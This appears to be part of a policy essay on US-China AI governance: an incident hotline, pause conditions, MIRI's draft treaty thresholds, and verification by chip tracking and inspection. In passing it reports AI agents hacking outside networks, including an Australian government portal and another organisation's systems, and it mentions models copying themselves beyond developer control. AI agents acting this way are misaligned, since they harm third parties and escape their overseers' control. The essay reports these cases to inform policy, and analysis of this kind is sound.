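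An agreement between the two governments, which the next section examines, could do more than the other methods because it could draw on both states' powers. The CAC can refuse to register a service, and Chinese leaders can order companies directly. Washington can relax or tighten its chip controls, which Beijing cares about far more than a certificate from SAFA. Together they could ban developers in both countries from publishing the weights of models above a set level of capability. China would give up more, since its companies rely on open weights to reach foreign customers, so it would probably ask for chips or market access in return.

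Such a limit would apply only to future releases. For models that people have already downloaded, the two governments could ask hosting sites to remove the most dangerous versions, and require cloud companies to watch for misuse and suppliers to screen orders for genetic material. They could also help owners of vulnerable networks repair them before they are attacked. None of this would delete the copies on private computers, so the timing of an agreement matters more with each new open-weight release.

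## Agreements between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents but have not agreed to limit how fast either country develops AI. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for global coordination. He and Trump agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

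### What the two governments have agreed

The White House announced both steps in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). There it promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for Trump's term "super intelligence". China's State Council published almost the same text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two versions side by side. The Chinese version kept the term AI, although the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace it.

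Neither text defines an incident. In July, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the negotiators to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The announcements do not define a frontier model either.

Trump had tried to lower expectations on the morning of his main meeting with Xi. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026)). Xi sounded more cautious that day, saying the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

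The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to evaluate advanced models before release, preserve human control, and report serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent told CNBC afterward that the leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision an AI system makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement includes this understanding.

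The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he had also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He therefore seems willing to discuss accidents and particular dangerous uses, but not a slower pace of development. The two governments have not clearly reached the lowest of Amodei's four levels of agreement.

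Some official Chinese sources now warn about AI in stronger terms. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and Beijing has other reasons to want more say in global AI rules. But officials can now raise the subject in Beijing more safely by citing the party's own journal.

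### What a hotline can do

The incident channel doesn't require either government to trust the other or admit inspectors. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape and break into a Chinese electricity supplier's network. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American servers. An American official calls to say it is an accident, lists the machines the agents are using, and promises to disconnect them within an hour. The Chinese officials can compare the list with their own logs and see whether the attack stops.

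The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked a government data portal in Australia, a country friendly to the United States. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar incident between them was not a deliberate attack.

A government could also place such a call to disguise a real attack. The call is still informative if governments make it more often after accidents than after attacks. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the break-in is deliberate. They expect Washington to call after 90 percent of accidents but only 30 percent of deliberate attacks. A call would lower their estimate of the chance that the break-in is deliberate to 12.5 percent, while silence would raise it to 75 percent.

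Once a hotline exists, silence can become dangerous, since Washington may fail to call simply because it doesn't know about an accident. Anthropic discovered in August that Claude had broken into another organisation's systems in January. If that organisation had been Chinese, the call would have come seven months late. A reliable hotline therefore depends partly on domestic law, and Congress has not required frontier developers to report such incidents to the federal government.

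A hotline also requires the other side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP, in comments published by The Straits Times, that the real questions are what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line.

The Cold War offers a model for settling the first of these. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States and China could agree on a similar list of AI incidents to report, starting with agents that enter a network in the other country and models that copy themselves beyond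 their developer's control.

Better communication can prevent an accident from leading to retaliation, but it doesn't make the accident less likely or give either government a reason to develop AI more slowly.

### What a pause would have to settle

Some people who build AI want governments to have that option. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for tools to pace automated AI research. They know this research better than most officials do, and many would probably lose money if it slowed down, so their concern deserves some weight. But such tools are of little use without an agreement on when to use them.

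In June, the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, said a credible pause must specify who takes part, what triggers and lifts it, who decides, and how the participants verify it. A weakness in any one of these can make the pause fail, even if the others are sound. Even with perfect inspections, a pause with no condition for lifting it would deter anyone who expects to benefit from AI. A clear trigger also achieves little if the country that sets it off can deny having done so.

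Neither the White House nor the Chinese government has answered any of these questions. The most detailed answers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

### The draft treaty from MIRI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary on each article. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, which goes much further than pacing it. They believe that nobody knows how to align such a system, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the halt.

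They put a treaty at the centre because they think a national pause would not last. They estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. The American lead in public models may now be closer to three months, which would shorten the six-month estimate and strengthen the case for a treaty.

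Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would form an Executive Council and could add other members. The council would act only by consensus, and each country could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. Any medium-sized training run in the coalition would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. This would reassure each country about the other, but it would also let either block a harmless project to gain an advantage in another dispute. The draft reduces that danger by exempting uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

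The draft's main limits are on the number of calculations used in training and the number of chips in one place. It measures chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.

| Threshold | Rule | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations in a training run | Banned above this | New models near or beyond the frontier of 2025 |
| 10²³ calculations in further training of an existing model | Banned above this | Large improvements to models that people already have, including open-weight ones |
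| 10²² calculations in a training run | Report and approval needed above this | Unapproved training methods, and signs that small models are becoming more capable |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Must be in a declared, monitored facility above this | Hardware that could carry out a banned run in secret |

The top limit is a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, and it would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but those are hard to predict, so they set a low cap on computing power to leave a margin for error.

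They set the chip limit to match the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist is unlikely to own that many, and training a banned model on them would take a long time. The chip limit fits the limit on existing models less well. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ calculations in about 73 days, so someone could break that rule on hardware that nobody monitors.

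### Why the draft also restricts research

A cap on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² after

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

By then, anyone could train it in a week on 16 unmonitored chips. A single breakthrough could shorten this period. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

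The draft therefore bans or controls research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training over many small sites, but still permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. These restrictions are probably the most objectionable part of the treaty, since governments would have to decide which mathematical ideas a scientist may pursue. But the arithmetic supports including them. If a treaty limits computing power and leaves research free, the limits will work for only a few years, unless the parties keep lowering them until they apply to ordinary computers.

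### How the pause would begin and end

The draft's limits would apply even without an alarming test result or an accident. Countries would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find all their larger chip clusters and bring them under monitoring. The authors suggest lifting the pause once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse.

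Lifting the pause would still take consensus, so either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely. A country that wanted to resume could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If it then pursued superintelligence anyway, the others could respond with sanctions and, eventually, stronger measures to disrupt the project. The paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

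These terms answer the Anthropic Institute's questions clearly, but neither government is likely to accept them now. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist and describe six stages that could lead up to the treaty.

| Stage | What happens |
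|---|---|
| One | The two leaders declare some uses off limits, including a first AI cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips |
| Two | Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential lists of important systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance |
| Three | The countries negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them |
| Four | The treaty takes effect |
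| Five | Researchers work on alignment and governments prepare for the social effects |
| Six | The world develops superintelligence safely |

The September channel belongs to stage two, and the unwritten understanding on military AI resembles a small part of stage one. Advance notice of large training runs is probably the most valuable early measure. It would not slow either country down, and each country's intelligence agencies could judge how honest the other's announcements were by checking them against what they knew about its data centres.

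### Counting chips

Large numbers of chips are the easiest to verify. A data centre with 100,000 of them is visible from space and draws as much power as a city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Whether that detection is good enough depends on the cap. The table uses their assumption that chips run at half their maximum speed.

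| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

Inspectors enforcing the draft treaty's cap would need to find clusters of 1,000 chips, and preferably much smaller ones, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 could exceed the cap in 12 days. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations, the level in California's law, a violator would need either several years or a data centre large enough to be seen by satellite. The higher cap would allow models far more capable than those MIRI considers safe, but the intelligence the two governments already have would come much closer to being enough to check compliance.

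New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new chips before anyone could hide them. China's growing chip industry would also need inspectors, as would Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under a special arrangement, although it can't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

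Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem, especially smuggled ones. Governments can search sales records, require owners to register, and reward employees who report a hidden site. These methods work well against a private company that breaks the rules, but poorly when the government itself is hiding the chips, because it controls the police who would search for them. For that case, the draft relies on foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections.

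### Seeing what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a new model or only running an existing one. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could therefore make large-scale training impractical by fitting slow network cables. They could also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun a sample of the jobs on computers they trust. If the declared code and data did not produce the recorded result, the operator would have to explain what the chips had been doing.

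For now, verifying compliance requires letting inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own activity even if a government tried to tamper with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. A government trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. But many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested, so a treaty signed next year would depend heavily on people with physical access to the sites.

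It is harder still to tell whether a running model is being used to serve customers or to design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered little, because models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially on their own. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI's contribution, suggests this assumption no longer holds. A treaty that stopped new training but let companies run their existing models freely might now allow much AI research to continue. The employees who signed the July letter asked for tools to deal with this part of the problem.

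### Detecting research inside a company

Ideas are the hardest thing to inspect, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper. The draft treaty therefore focuses on people. The authors estimate that the leading companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is close to the forbidden subjects.

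Tracking scientists could help detect a secret project, since those who suddenly vanish from conferences and company payrolls may have joined one. This approach could expose a large programme, but it would probably miss five talented people with a new idea. Constant surveillance would also seriously harm researchers who had done nothing wrong, particularly in a country where they could not challenge it in court.

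METR's work inside Anthropic provides some practical experience of embedded auditing, but under much easier conditions. Anthropic invited METR, yet it still withholds details of its model architecture. Treaty inspectors would need to see all the code and data for any monitored run, and one of them would work for a rival government. The draft bars them from carrying away data, but it can't stop them from remembering the ideas they see. Until engineers can prove that a training run followed the rules without revealing how it worked, companies will have a strong reason to resist inspection.

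The understanding about military AI is also close to impossible to verify. A government won't show its weapons software to a rival, and a demonstration of one version doesn't establish how the next will behave. Even if both governments comply honestly, human control may mean little in practice, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target is technically involved in the decision but has almost no time to evaluate it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

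### How far nuclear arms control is a guide

The nuclear treaties show that enemies can accept intrusive inspections. Washington and Moscow signed the START treaty in 1991, and in the first few years after it took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases hundreds of times. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and collects data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Scher and colleagues use these examples to argue that monitoring data centres is politically possible. They caution that precedent shows a measure can be adopted but doesn't show that it will work.

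Cameras in every registered data centre would miss activity at unregistered ones. Nuclear inspections in Iraq had the same weakness. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to the sites it had declared, while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA learned the extent of that programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared material.

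Nuclear agreements are also easier to verify than AI agreements for physical reasons. Enriching uranium leaves traces that an inspector can pick up with a cotton swab, sometimes years later, whereas a chip that trained an illegal model last month looks like any other chip. The amount of material needed for a bomb is also fairly stable. The IAEA's benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The computing power needed for a given AI capability reportedly falls threefold every year. If the uranium benchmark had fallen that fast, it would have dropped below half a gram within a decade, which is too little for inspectors to track.

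An AI treaty may also differ from a nuclear one in how much failure is acceptable. People usually consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty a success because only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a treaty that let even one country build it would have failed completely. Someone who thinks the danger is mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons can accept an imperfect agreement, because fewer dangerous models would still mean less harm.

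The test ban of 1963 is a better guide for an AI agreement than the larger treaties. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were harder to detect. They signed the treaty less than seven weeks after Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline, but they had been negotiating over tests since 1958. START was also slow, taking nine years of intermittent talks. Banning what the parties can already detect, and leaving the rest for later, would suit AI. The equivalent today would be a cap on the largest training runs, with research and smaller runs unrestricted until verification improved.

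### Belfield's alternative

In *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes building an international system from national laws. Each country would first regulate developers that use large amounts of computing power. It could require them to assess risks, get approval in advance, and report how they use their data centres. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national systems and monitor how well they work.

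A further agreement would give countries a reason to join by barring those without a certified system from importing advanced AI chips. Similarly, the United States stops airlines from starting new routes to American airports if their home country's safety regulator falls short of international standards. Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

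The proposals differ most in whom the inspectors check. Belfield's agency would mainly check regulators, while the MIRI treaty would have foreign inspectors check chips and researchers. Checking regulators is cheaper and less intrusive, and it should work for a country that is honest but has weak rules. It is a poor defence against a government that helps its leading developer cheat, which is what the United States and China fear most about each other.

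The reward also suits most countries better than it suits China. American export controls already keep the best chips from Chinese developers, and Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", according to KJZZ. Beijing has little reason to seek a certificate unless it would bring better chips. If Washington offered them, it would give up part of its lead in exchange for safety rules, which many in Congress would oppose.

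Belfield's plan has the advantage that governments can begin without an agreement. They would also give up less than under a halt, because AI development could continue. But the plan requires national rules that can be harmonised, and at the end of 2026 the United States has no federal safety law for frontier models, while China's binding rules deal mostly with the content that chatbots produce for the public.

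### Treaty now, no talks, or laws at home first

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the United States to pursue a treaty now. The best reason to hurry is that verification gets harder with time. Each year there are millions more chips to find, smaller clusters become more capable, and more open-weight models end up on private computers. Neither government is known to have a large secret AI facility today, but either could build one as it came to see AI as decisive in war. If negotiators wait for perfect inspection technology, it could arrive too late to be useful. A treaty signed quickly would still need verification, because without it the more honest country could end up worse off.

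Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, opposes any talks with China on AI. The most persuasive argument for his position is that China could cheat on a treaty more easily than the United States could. An American company that secretly broke a treaty would have to hide it from journalists, courts, Congress and its own employees, who can resign and talk. A Chinese company ordered to break one would face much less scrutiny. The United States also has far more computing power, so it would give up more under an equal limit. Even the offer of talks might lead Washington to relax its chip controls to keep the negotiations friendly, and Beijing could then prolong the talks while its developers caught up.

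This is a good argument against a slowdown that nobody can verify, but a much weaker one against a hotline, which gives China neither chips nor time. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid and the United States refused to talk, it would be relying on Beijing to guess correctly that the break-in was not an attack. The argument also weakens as inspections improve, because inspectors in China would partly make up for the lack of a free press.

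People who want domestic standards first can argue that a president can't promise what American law doesn't let him deliver. No federal statute clearly allows the government to cap a training run or place foreign inspectors in a private data centre. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until 1997, and Congress did not pass the law applying it to private companies until 1998. A similar delay with AI would outlast several generations of models. Domestic rules would also give American negotiators tested definitions of "frontier model" and "incident", which the September agreement lacks.

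The weakness of this position is that a domestic limit strict enough to matter may never pass while legislators believe China will ignore it. Congress could avoid this deadlock by creating regulatory powers before imposing limits. It could require owners to register large chip clusters and developers to report serious incidents, and authorise a training cap that would take effect only if China accepted an equivalent one. The register would be useful even if talks with China failed, because officials need to know where chips are to stop smugglers from sending them there.
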